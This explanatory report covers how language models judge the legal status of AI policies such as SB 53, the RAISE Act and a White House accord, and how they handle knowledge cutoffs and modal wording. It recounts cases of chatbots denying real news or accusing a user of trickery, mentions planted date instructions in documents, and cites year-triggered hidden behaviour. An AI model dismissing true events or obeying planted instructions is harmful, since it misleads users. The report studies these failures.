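# How AI models handle proposed, future and unverifiable policy, and when they report it as fact

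## What counts as settled policy, and what a model can know about it

People use large language models to summarise, compare and assess policy documents. Many of these documents describe policy that is not in force, including bills before a legislature, statutes that take effect next year, draft frameworks, forecasts and scenarios written for an exercise. A summary of such a document can get every provision right and still mislead through overstated status, which means reporting the policy as further along or more certain than the source supports.

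AGORA, an online tracker of AI policy documents, contains a small example of a proposal reported as fact. Its entry on a White House proposal, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), includes a machine-generated summary with the line "Preempts state AI laws to maintain federal standards." Preempting a state law means displacing it with federal law, which the framework does not do because it is only a proposal. AGORA's editors note under the summary that the document "has not been enacted or otherwise finalized". Anyone who copies the line without that notice misstates the law in every state with an AI statute.

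### The stages of a policy's life

A policy's status is where it stands on a given date: imagined, forecast, proposed, passed, in force, amended or repealed. In an American state, a legislator introduces a bill and each chamber votes on it. If the second chamber changes the text, the first votes again to accept the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. A signed bill is law, but its duties start on its effective date, which can be months or years later, and individual sections can have their own effective dates.

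California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the most advanced AI models, shows how loosely people use the words for these steps. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Artificial intelligence models* lists the bill as passing the Senate on 28 May 2025, passing the Assembly on 12 September and becoming law on 29 September. LegiScan's *CA SB53* dates the Senate's vote to accept the Assembly's changes to 13 September, but LegiScan's status line reads "Passed on September 29 2025 - 100% progression". "Passed" there means the day the bill became law, sixteen days after the last vote and three months before its duties began.

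A bill can also pass the legislature and never become law. Both chambers of the California Legislature approved *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The bill's text includes the approval dates and opens as a statute would, with "An act to add Chapter 22.6". The space for its chapter number is blank, but a reader would find little else in the text to show that its duties never became binding.

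In New York, the governor can sign a bill on the understanding that lawmakers will change it afterwards. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes these changes as "chapter amendments". The New York State Assembly's official list of laws starting in July 2026, *New Laws Taking Effect* (2026), puts a chapter of 2025 and a chapter of 2026 together under a single effective date. The year in a law's name is therefore a poor guide to when it starts or which text applies.

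The last question is whom a law in force covers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Both must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, but only the large developer must write and publish a safety framework. Because the revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, a company may have to publish a framework one year and not the next, even if the law doesn't change.

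### Four instruments on 6 December 2026

SB 53 is the most settled of the four. According to Goodwin, it took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute doesn't state its own effective date, which comes from California's general rule on when new statutes start. "January 1, 2026" appears once in the official text, in the legislative counsel's digest, but there it refers to a different law about training data. If someone pastes the complete statute into a prompt and asks when it took effect, the prompt won't contain the answer, and a model could mistake the other law's date for it.

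Parts of SB 53 are not yet operating. The state's first annual report on safety incidents is due from 1 January 2027. The section on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, becomes operative "only upon an appropriation", so lawmakers must first fund it. The signing notice, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), omits that condition and simply says the law "establishes" a consortium to plan the cluster. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the money, says on its site that nobody can form the consortium until the legislature provides it. Whether the consortium exists at a given time therefore depends on California's budget acts. The statute also does not apply where federal law preempts it, so the status of the White House framework matters a great deal to an analysis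 of SB 53.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is law but not yet in force. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and that, from 1 January 2027, it will cover companies with over $500 million in revenue. Accounts differ on which version she signed. The law firm Fisher Phillips told clients in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* that Hochul had "just signed a revised version", and Andrews also described a final text with lighter duties. But *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025), citing The New York Times, reported that she signed the original bill and that lawmakers agreed to make the changes the next year.

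Later events fit Ha's account. Lawmakers introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* (2026), which relies on a law firm's alert. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) gives the same signing date. So when Fisher Phillips described the amended text as law in December, neither chamber had passed it. The mistake probably did its clients little harm because the changes did go through, but if the deal had collapsed, they would have been preparing for the wrong statute.

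Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed on 29 May 2026, is now law, but its duties begin on two different dates. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection begin on that date, while the safety framework and independent audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028. Secondary sources disagree about when the bill was signed, even among alerts from large law firms. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 6 July, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. The state's own bill record should settle the date.

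You can't tell from a provision's wording whether it is in force. The definition of "catastrophic risk" in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins with the same phrases as California's, including the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, but only one of the two definitions is in force today.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement, not law. President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps and quotes the Accord's only mention of possible legislation, that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Trump described the one-page pact in stronger terms,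 calling it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) and "almost like a constitution" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

On 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The White House said they also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. "Will aim to" is a hedge, a phrase that limits the strength of a claim, and it is easily lost. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, kept it in a table of the commitments but opened the article by saying that companies had "set deadlines" for board reviews.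 More importantly, Stan made clear that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Other coverage overstated the document's status. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), an Indian news agency's report in Free Press Journal, says that the document "mandates" four layers of control and that companies "must" empower an internal team, although the article's opening summary uses the word "voluntary". A model that accurately summarized the body of that article would report a mandate, so the error can come from the source rather than the model.

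| Instrument | Accurate on 6 December 2026 | Overstated |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but its CalCompute section operates only once lawmakers fund it. | SB 53 has given California a public AI computing cluster. |
| RAISE Act (New York) | New York has enacted the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. | New York now regulates large AI developers under the RAISE Act. |
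| SB 315 (Illinois) | Illinois has enacted a law whose annual audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. | Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from January 2027. |
| White House Accord | Six companies have volunteered to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. | The White House requires six AI companies to undergo external audits. |

The Illinois error is the hardest to catch because January 2027 is the act's correct effective date. A checker who looked up only that date would approve the sentence.

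### How a policy reaches a model

A language model learns by predicting each next word or word-fragment in its training text. Software compares each guess with the real text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to make the next guess a little better. The model can later recall only those facts about a law that the adjustments preserved. The training text stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. The effective cutoff, the date up to which a model knows a given subject, is often earlier than the one its developer declares.

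At the end of August 2025, SB 53 had passed one of two chambers, the RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's decision, the Illinois legislature was nine months from passing SB 315, and the Accord did not exist. If a user in December 2026 asks a model with that training cutoff about SB 53, it may well answer that the bill is pending. That answer was once correct, but by then it understates the bill's status because the model's training data is out of date.

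A model can only get newer material as text supplied while it is in use. The user can paste a document into the prompt, or the system around the model can run a search and insert the results. Neither changes the numbers fixed in training, so the model draws on both what it learned in training and the new text, and the two may conflict. A post-cutoff document is a text about events after the knowledge cutoff. Today's date is also newer information. A model has no clock, so it has to guess the date unless the prompt includes it or the model can look it up.

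A model that can search still needs to check dates. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) is a careful alert from the weeks between the Illinois vote and the governor's signature, and it uses "if enacted" and "would" throughout. A search in December may still return it, and a model that keeps all its hedges will describe the bill as pending five months after it became law.

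### Two opposite errors

The opposite of overstating a policy's status is date confusion, the error of treating the true present date, or true recent events, as fictional, hypothetical or a test. A model with the August 2025 cutoff might respond to a news report of the Accord by saying that no such agreement exists and that the text looks like a scenario. This inference is understandable given the model's training data, because a signed accord on "super intelligence" resembles many invented ones.

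A crude remedy for either error worsens the other, because it works by making the model more or less willing to believe what it reads. Suppose a model reads ten documents from after its training cutoff. Seven report real enactments, and three set out drafts in the confident present tense that drafters favour. If the model is told to treat anything absent from its training as unconfirmed, and obeys completely, it will avoid overstating the drafts but wrongly doubt the seven laws. If it is told to assume that time has passed and that documents describe the world, it will accept the seven laws but also report the three drafts as law. The numbers are invented, but any rule that applies to all the documents alike involves this trade-off. Avoiding it requires evidence that separates a law from a draft, such as a chapter number, a signing date or an official bill record, and a model that uses that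 evidence.

### Stating how sure one is

Where that evidence runs out, an analyst can still give a probability, and there are standard ways to mark it. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of such statements that prove true: of all the claims a model makes at 80%, about 80% should hold up. The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, grades each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80% that a governor will sign a bill:

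Governor signs: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04  
Governor vetoes: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, and lower scores are better. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell which bills will pass. If one bill in ten becomes law, a model that gives every bill a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and averages 0.09. A model that gave 70% to each bill that passed and 5% to each that failed would be underconfident and therefore less well calibrated, but would average about 0.011. Calibration and the Brier score both require questions that specify a date, because the answer can change. For example, the answer to "Is the RAISE Act in force?" will change from no to yes on 1 January 2027 unless something intervenes.

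A probability doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for American intelligence agencies, treats likelihood and confidence separately. The 2015 version assigns ranges to words of likelihood, so "likely" means 55 to 80% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's knowledge of the subject. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. They must also distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments.

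Under that standard, an analyst might write that the Illinois audit duty will very likely begin on schedule in January 2028. A separate sentence would state low confidence in that judgment, because there is little evidence yet about what Congress will do with state AI laws. Ordinary hedges don't distinguish likelihood from confidence. The same word expresses uncertainty about a future event in "audits may begin in 2028" and incomplete evidence about a past one in "the governor may have signed on 6 July".

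## How models judge today's date and events after their training

A language model has no clock. If the prompt doesn't give the date, the model must infer it from clues, such as the dates in a pasted document, or fall back on its training data.

A model that infers today's date from its training data will guess too early. People go on writing about an event for years, so when a developer collects training text, the web still holds little about the last few months. The developer then takes more months to release the model. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) lists release dates beside declared cutoffs. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 four months after its cutoff, and OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B thirteen months after. Since people keep using a model long after its release, a model with no date in its prompt should assume that about a year has passed since its cutoff.

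Putting the date in the prompt fixes only part of the problem. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured the year a model treats as current in two ways. It asked the model directly, and it also gave the model fragments such as "In 1960 there", varying the year, to compare the probability of past verbs ("was", "were") with that of present and future verbs ("is", "are", "will"). The first year for which present and future verbs were more probable counted as the model's present.

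The researchers then named a target year in the prompt, testing each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. When asked the year, a small version of Olmo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, gave the target year in 94.6% of cases, but its verbs shifted to match in only 1.7%. The largest model in the comparison, Qwen3.5-27B, always gave the right year and shifted its verbs in 53.3% of cases. Most of the target years are decades from the present, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty of an ordinary gap of a year or two. Still, tense is one of the main ways to show a policy's status in a summary. A model that correctly gives the date as December 2026 might write that SB 53 "will take effect" in January 2026. The study tested sentence fragments, not summaries, so it does not show how often summaries contain this error.

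A model's answer to what year it is comes largely from supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which the model imitates example answers. Before that stage, the small Olmo model's answers averaged 2011 and varied widely with the wording of the question. Afterwards, it answered 2023 every time. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted all the years in the example answers by a fixed amount, the model's answer shifted by the same amount.

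Dates in a prompt also affect what a model recalls. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of 15 models from seven developers, found that a date in the prompt triggered recall of events after that date in all six of the 2026 models it tested. The effect also appeared in four of five 2025 models, but in none of the three 2024 models where it could be measured. A recent model told that it is June 2025 can therefore still recall what happened to a bill that September.

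### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the term "effective cutoff" and a way to measure it, by testing how surprising a model finds different dated versions of the same text. The measure of surprise is perplexity. For a text of N tokens (words or word-fragments):

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens) )

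A model that gives each token in a text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4 on that text, as though it were choosing among four equally likely continuations each time. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model.

The researchers collected monthly versions of the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the most extreme results, and averaged the rest by month. They treated the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

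Three groups of models trained on a dataset called the Pile most closely matched Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the same month as the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. The RedPajama model most closely matched versions from 2019, even though its developers had included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023.

Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to how developers assemble training data. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, collects old copies of a page along with new ones. The software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ by a few words, so the current version of a page may end up beside many outdated ones.

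The same problem can affect legal texts, and Cheng and colleagues use an out-of-date tax code as their opening example. New York's RAISE Act is a likely case. Lawyers and reporters wrote a lot about the 2025 text, but the governor didn't sign the amendments until March 2026. A model with an April 2026 cutoff could have learned the superseded version much better than the one that will apply.

The perplexity method needs the probabilities a model assigns, which limits it mainly to open models. Marone says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that the team also analysed some closed models but could not verify those findings.

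LLMLagBench needs only a model's answers to questions, so it works on closed models. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions. By hand, they selected 1,713 that nobody could have reliably answered before the news broke, such as when an actor died, or about seven for each week. The prompt told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't have the answer. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions.

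An algorithm then searched for dates when the scores dropped. It divides the timeline into stretches with a steady average score and applies a penalty for each extra division, so that it doesn't treat every week of low scores as a cutoff. It can find several breaks in one model's scores. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited set of later material, but they can't see the training data.

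The table gives some of their results, with the share of questions each model declined to answer after its last break.

| Model | Cutoff declared by developer | Cutoff given by the model | Measured breaks | Declined after last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
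| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

Asking a model for its knowledge cutoff is an unreliable way to find it. Every model here except GPT-4o gave an earlier date than its developer did, and GPT-OSS-120B was off by almost three years. The last column matters more for policy work. Claude Sonnet 4 would usually decline to answer a question about a law passed after its cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B attempted about two thirds of such questions and got most of them wrong.

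More than half of the benchmark's questions came from two British outlets, the Independent and the Daily Mail. A state bill gets far less coverage than the stories in the benchmark, so a model's effective cutoff for legislation is probably earlier than these dates.

### Cutoffs of models in use in 2026

Declared cutoffs now differ by more than a year between models. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) gives 20 April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7 and August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Google's Gemma-4-31B has the earliest cutoff of the four, January 2025, according to *Re-Search* (2026). GPT-6 Sol's cutoff falls after the signing of the RAISE Act amendments but before the Illinois vote. Gemma's falls before either chamber in California had voted on SB 53.

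Few newer models have measured cutoffs, and these don't always fall before the declared ones. DeepSeek states in its public summary that it collected some of the training data for V4-Flash no later than about May 2025, but *Re-Search* cites an audit that puts the effective cutoff in July.

Estimates of GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff conflict. *Re-Search* lists a declared cutoff of August 2025. According to a post on OpenAI's user forum, *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, OpenAI's built-in prompt gives the model a cutoff of June 2024. Another forum user got news up to June 2025 from the model without web search. Tests by a commercial site, Grounding Page, put the cutoff between May and July 2024. Those tests may reflect the prompt instead of the model's knowledge, because a model given a June 2024 cutoff might decline questions about later events that it could have answered.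 Pęzik and colleagues track refusals separately because of this risk.

### True events reported as false

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Within hours, Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, said such claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events". Claude searched the web and corrected itself. The AI critic Gary Marcus confirms in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google avoided the error.

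Wired said the wrong answers were expected, because the ChatGPT model it used had a cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed. It put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January and got a correct answer based on a web search. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, and that the fault therefore lay in how the system decided whether to search. Marcus, who found the problem gone within hours, thinks OpenAI patched it.

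Either way, ChatGPT first answered without searching. That explains why it had no information about the raid, but not why it denied that the raid had happened. A model with a 2024 cutoff could have answered that it had no information about January 2026. Such denials can also occur long after the news breaks. Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* includes a user's account of ChatGPT insisting on 22 April that Zohran Mamdani was not mayor of New York, almost four months after he was sworn in.

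Some summaries of Wired's article repeated the error it described. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* says Wired tested the chatbots with "a fabricated scenario". msinformationtech's *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026) puts the chatbots' answers under a heading about a "Fictional Crisis". Both pages read as if a model wrote them, although neither is labeled that way. If one did, these are the closest examples here to date confusion in policy work, because the model was given an accurate report of a real event and produced a summary that called the event invented.

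### Gemini and the year

Google's Gemini models have the longest public record of date confusion. In April 2025 a user posted *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* on Google's developer forum. The model's reasoning had dismissed the year 2025 in some files as "likely just a system clock issue". When the user objected, Gemini apologised but described 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now".

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued with Gemini 3 about what year it was in November 2025, the day before the model's release. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes him as saying that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". The model's replies accused him of trying to trick it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had training data only through 2024 and no internet connection at first.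 Once it could search, it accepted the date and apologised.

In February 2026, a user of Gemini 3 Pro published some of the reasoning the model had produced before answering questions about the news. The model had search results and a prompt that gave the correct date, but its reasoning still treated reports from 2026 as satire or an alternate reality, and newly released AI models as hypothetical. In one case, it treated the date in the prompt as further evidence of a test.

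The answers were still nearly always reasonable. When asked who led the Department of War, Gemini named Pete Hegseth. A reader who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect a problem. But the reasoning for a question about surprising events of 2026 included a plan to use scheduled events to write a forecast as though it were current news. If a model confused about the date follows such a plan, it could report that a hearing took place or a policy took effect just because it was scheduled.

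A model can also replace new information with something older from its training without flagging the change. A developer reported on Google's developer forum that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which they were using to tidy up voice transcripts, repeatedly changed "Claude Sonnet 5" to "Sonnet 3.5", a product in its training data. A model summarizing policy could likewise replace a new statute's name or number with an older one without warning the reader.

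### Google DeepMind's retraining experiment

These cases don't explain why date confusion happens. A Google DeepMind team looked for the cause and published its results in June 2026. The team's earlier post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, had compared finished Gemini models with versions that had gone through only pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and supervised fine-tuning. The two groups behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests, which suggested that most safety traits come from these early stages.

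The follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, tested date confusion with 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents dated 2026. Another model read each response, including the reasoning, and flagged any doubt that the year was really 2026. The score was the percentage of responses flagged.

The researchers started from a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and fine-tuned copies of it on the same 10,000 prompts, chosen at random from Olmo 3's training set. They changed only the example answers. One copy learned from Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. The others learned from answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

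The copy trained on Gemini's answers doubted the date, while the copy trained on Olmo's did not. Across the three sets of answers each written by a single model, copies tended to score higher when the model that wrote their answers scored higher, but every copy scored lower than that model. When the researchers mixed Gemini and Olmo answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

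Next, the researchers looked for the answers responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, either Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. The researchers treated those prompts differently from the rest in four training runs.

| The 734 prompts with date mentions | The other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Appeared |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Did not appear |
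| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Remained, almost unchanged |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Did not appear |

The second and third runs both removed every Gemini answer that mentioned a date. Replacing those answers with Olmo's eliminated the trait, but deleting them did not. So the other 9,266 Gemini answers must have carried enough of the trait to reproduce it when no date examples counteracted it.

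Google DeepMind offers two explanations for this and can't yet choose between them. The remaining answers may contain milder forms of the same doubt that the filter missed. Or the model may infer from the answers as a whole what sort of assistant would write them, and that sort of assistant also doubts dates. Gemini's pretraining can't be enough by itself to cause the trait, because every copy in the experiment started from the same pretrained model. The original Gemini fine-tuning prompts aren't necessary, since the trait appeared with Olmo's prompts.

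A gap in knowledge is therefore not enough to cause date confusion. All the copies had the same pretraining and so lacked the same information about 2026, but only some responded with disbelief. Models learn from examples how to react to unfamiliar news, and a few hundred good examples on the right subject can change that reaction. Deleting the bad examples without adding good ones will probably leave the trait in place.

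The score measured doubt, not the quality of the summaries. The copy trained on Olmo's answers might accept a forged document or an unpassed bill as readily as a real law, but Google DeepMind did not test this.

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, a reader described a quick test that found disbelief in two Gemma models, Google's open family, but not much more than in Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, so the trait isn't confined to Google. None of these tests covers a model released since the middle of 2026. The latest models have more recent cutoffs, which should make them less likely at first to disbelieve current dates and events, but the gap between their cutoff and the present grows every month they stay in use.

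### When suspicion is reasonable

Some doubt about surprising documents is useful. Many of the pictures that circulated of Maduro's capture were fake, although the capture did happen. EBU's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that a watermark detector traced some of them to Google's AI tools. Tuquero (2026), in *After Nicolás Maduro’s capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral*, also found fake pictures of a protest in New York. A chatbot could have correctly rejected those images and still been wrong to conclude that the capture never happened.

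Documents can also contain planted instructions, text meant to steer the model rather than inform the reader. An attacker could add a line to a web page stating that it is now 2028 and that a certain act is in force. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change to the current year triggered hidden behaviour in a model. A date in a retrieved document therefore deserves less trust than one supplied by the system that runs the model.

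The absence of an event from a model's training data is not by itself a reason to doubt the event if it is dated after the training cutoff. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of the documents a model receives describe real events and 10% describe invented ones. The training data won't contain the invented events, and if the documents are dated after the cutoff, it won't contain the real ones either. The absence therefore doesn't help distinguish real events from invented ones, and the chance that the event is real stays at 90%.

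Now suppose the event was front-page news two years before the cutoff, and that the model fails to remember only 5% of such events. The chance that the event is real falls to:

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 31%

Minor legislation from shortly before the cutoff is an intermediate case. If the model misses 70% of real bills of that kind, the same formula gives about 86%. So a model needs a realistic estimate of its effective cutoff on the subject. If it treats its knowledge as complete up to the declared date, it will rate real laws from the last months of its training data as doubtful.

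If the model with a cutoff of August 2025 receives a news report on the White House Accord of September 2026 and can search, it should look for the text of the Accord or an independent report before answering. If it can't search, a good summary would attribute the news of the signing to the report, keep the report's description of the Accord as voluntary, and add that the model has no independent information about events that recent. It would not call the Accord fictional or discuss whether the request is a test. If the user asks about the Accord without supplying a document, the model should answer that its information ends before September 2026. It would repeat ChatGPT's mistake about Maduro if it replied that there is no such agreement.

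## How models read proposals, hypotheticals and stated beliefs

A model with the right date and the right document can still misread a policy's status. Documents about future policy often mark that status with small words such as "would", "may" and "if", and a reader who misses one can mistake a proposal for a law.

Linguists use the term "modality" for the way language presents something as possible, planned, required or imagined instead of actual. *The Possible, the Plausible, and the Desirable* (Pyatkin, Sadde et al., 2021) separates plausibility from priority. Plausibility concerns what may be true, given what the speaker knows, how the world works or what someone can do. Priority concerns what someone requires, wants or plans. Nouns ("a plan to"), adjectives ("necessary") and adverbs ("probably") can also express these meanings, so a search for "may" and "would" will miss many cases.

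Small changes to one invented sentence show how much depends on this wording.

| Version | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| The government requires AI developers to hire auditors. | The duty is in force. |
| The government will require AI developers to hire auditors. | The duty is not in force yet. The writer expects it, but the basis could be a signed law or only a promise. |
| The government plans to require AI developers to hire auditors. | Officials intend to create the duty and may never do so. |
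| The government may require AI developers to hire auditors. | Either the duty is a possibility, or the government has the legal power to impose it. |
| If the government required AI developers to hire auditors, small firms would leave. | The writer treats both the duty and the departures as imaginary. |
| The minister said that the government requires AI developers to hire auditors. | The minister said so. The writer doesn't vouch for it. |
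| The minister acknowledged that the government requires AI developers to hire auditors. | The writer also treats the duty as real. |
| The bill requires AI developers to hire auditors. | The bill's text contains the duty, which may have no legal force. |

The sentence about the bill is easy to get wrong because it contains no hedge. It uses "requires", just as a sentence about a law in force would, and only the noun "bill" shows the difference. A summary that changes only "the bill" to "the government" overstates the policy's status. AGORA's machine-generated line "Preempts state AI laws" had a similar fault because it had no subject to show that the document was a proposal.

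Even when a law is in force, a reader can learn from it only what companies must do, not whether any of them has hired an auditor.

### Sorting events into facts and possibilities

Event factuality detection is the task of deciding whether an event in a text happened, did not happen or only may have happened. A list of modal words is not enough to decide this. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example "She was able to reach the shore", which describes an ability but also implies that she got there.

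*MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) was the largest dataset for the task when it appeared. It has 112,276 events and five labels, which combine how certain the text is with whether the event took place. The examples below are invented.

| Label | Meaning | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT+ | Certainly happened | 105,209 | The governor signed the bill. |
| CT− | Certainly did not happen | 2,330 | The governor did not sign the bill. |
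| PS+ | Possibly happened | 3,874 | The governor may have signed the bill. |
| PS− | Possibly did not happen | 540 | The governor probably did not sign the bill. |
| Uu | The text doesn't settle it | 323 | Reporters asked whether the governor had signed the bill. |

Human annotators had to judge each event from the text alone. For events labelled CT−, PS+ or PS−, they also marked the words that justified the label, such as "may". When two groups labelled the same 100 documents, they agreed on 96.1% of the labels.

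Li and colleagues hoped to save some of this labour by having GPT-3.5 pick out the obvious facts first. In a trial on 500 events, they asked the model directly for one of the five labels, and it recognised 96% of the facts but only 19% of the other events. They then reduced the choice to fact or non-fact and gave the model step-by-step rules that told it to choose "non-fact" when unsure. This time it recognised 97% of the non-facts but only about 17% of the facts. A blanket instruction to doubt policy documents involves the same trade-off.

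GPT-4 did better, but not on PS+ events, which matter most here. In a test on 2,000 events, it found 95% of the plain facts but only 56% of the events that the annotators had labelled PS+. When it chose that label, it was right 45% of the time. A small model that the researchers trained on the dataset was right more often when it chose PS+ (62%), but it found only 38% of such events.

About 94% of the events in the dataset are plain facts, so a program that called every event a fact would be right about 94% of the time but would find no proposals. Anyone testing a model on policy documents should therefore score proposals separately.

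The labels are also too coarse for policy unless the analyst applies them to each stage of a law separately. A new bill and a signed law that starts next year both contain duties that have not begun. On 6 December 2026, New York's RAISE Act has certainly been signed but has not yet taken effect, and a single label for the whole act would leave out one of those facts.

### When prior knowledge interferes with reading

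Some of these errors happen because a model draws on what it learned in training when it should be reading the text. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, designed an experiment to separate the two. They chose 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for. For each question they wrote a one-sentence text in three versions:

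- a true one, in which Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights
- a false one, in which she fought for immigrants' rights
- an imaginary one, in which "the Zogloxians" fought for women's rights

The model had to copy its answer from the text or return "None" if the text didn't answer the question. The researchers altered each sentence in five ways. They negated it, put "it is unlikely that" in front of it, added a modal verb ("might have fought"), or turned it into either half of an unreal conditional ("If the Zogloxians had fought..."). The question stayed the same, but the altered sentences no longer answered it, so the correct response was always "None".

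The experiment covered GPT-4, Llama 2, Mixtral and two versions of GPT-3.5. All handled the plain imaginary sentences almost perfectly, and all but Mixtral coped well with simple negation. Every model scored much lower on modal verbs and conditionals. Basmov and colleagues read through ChatGPT's mistakes on the altered imaginary sentences and found that in 94.64% of them the model had answered as though the sentence were a plain statement.

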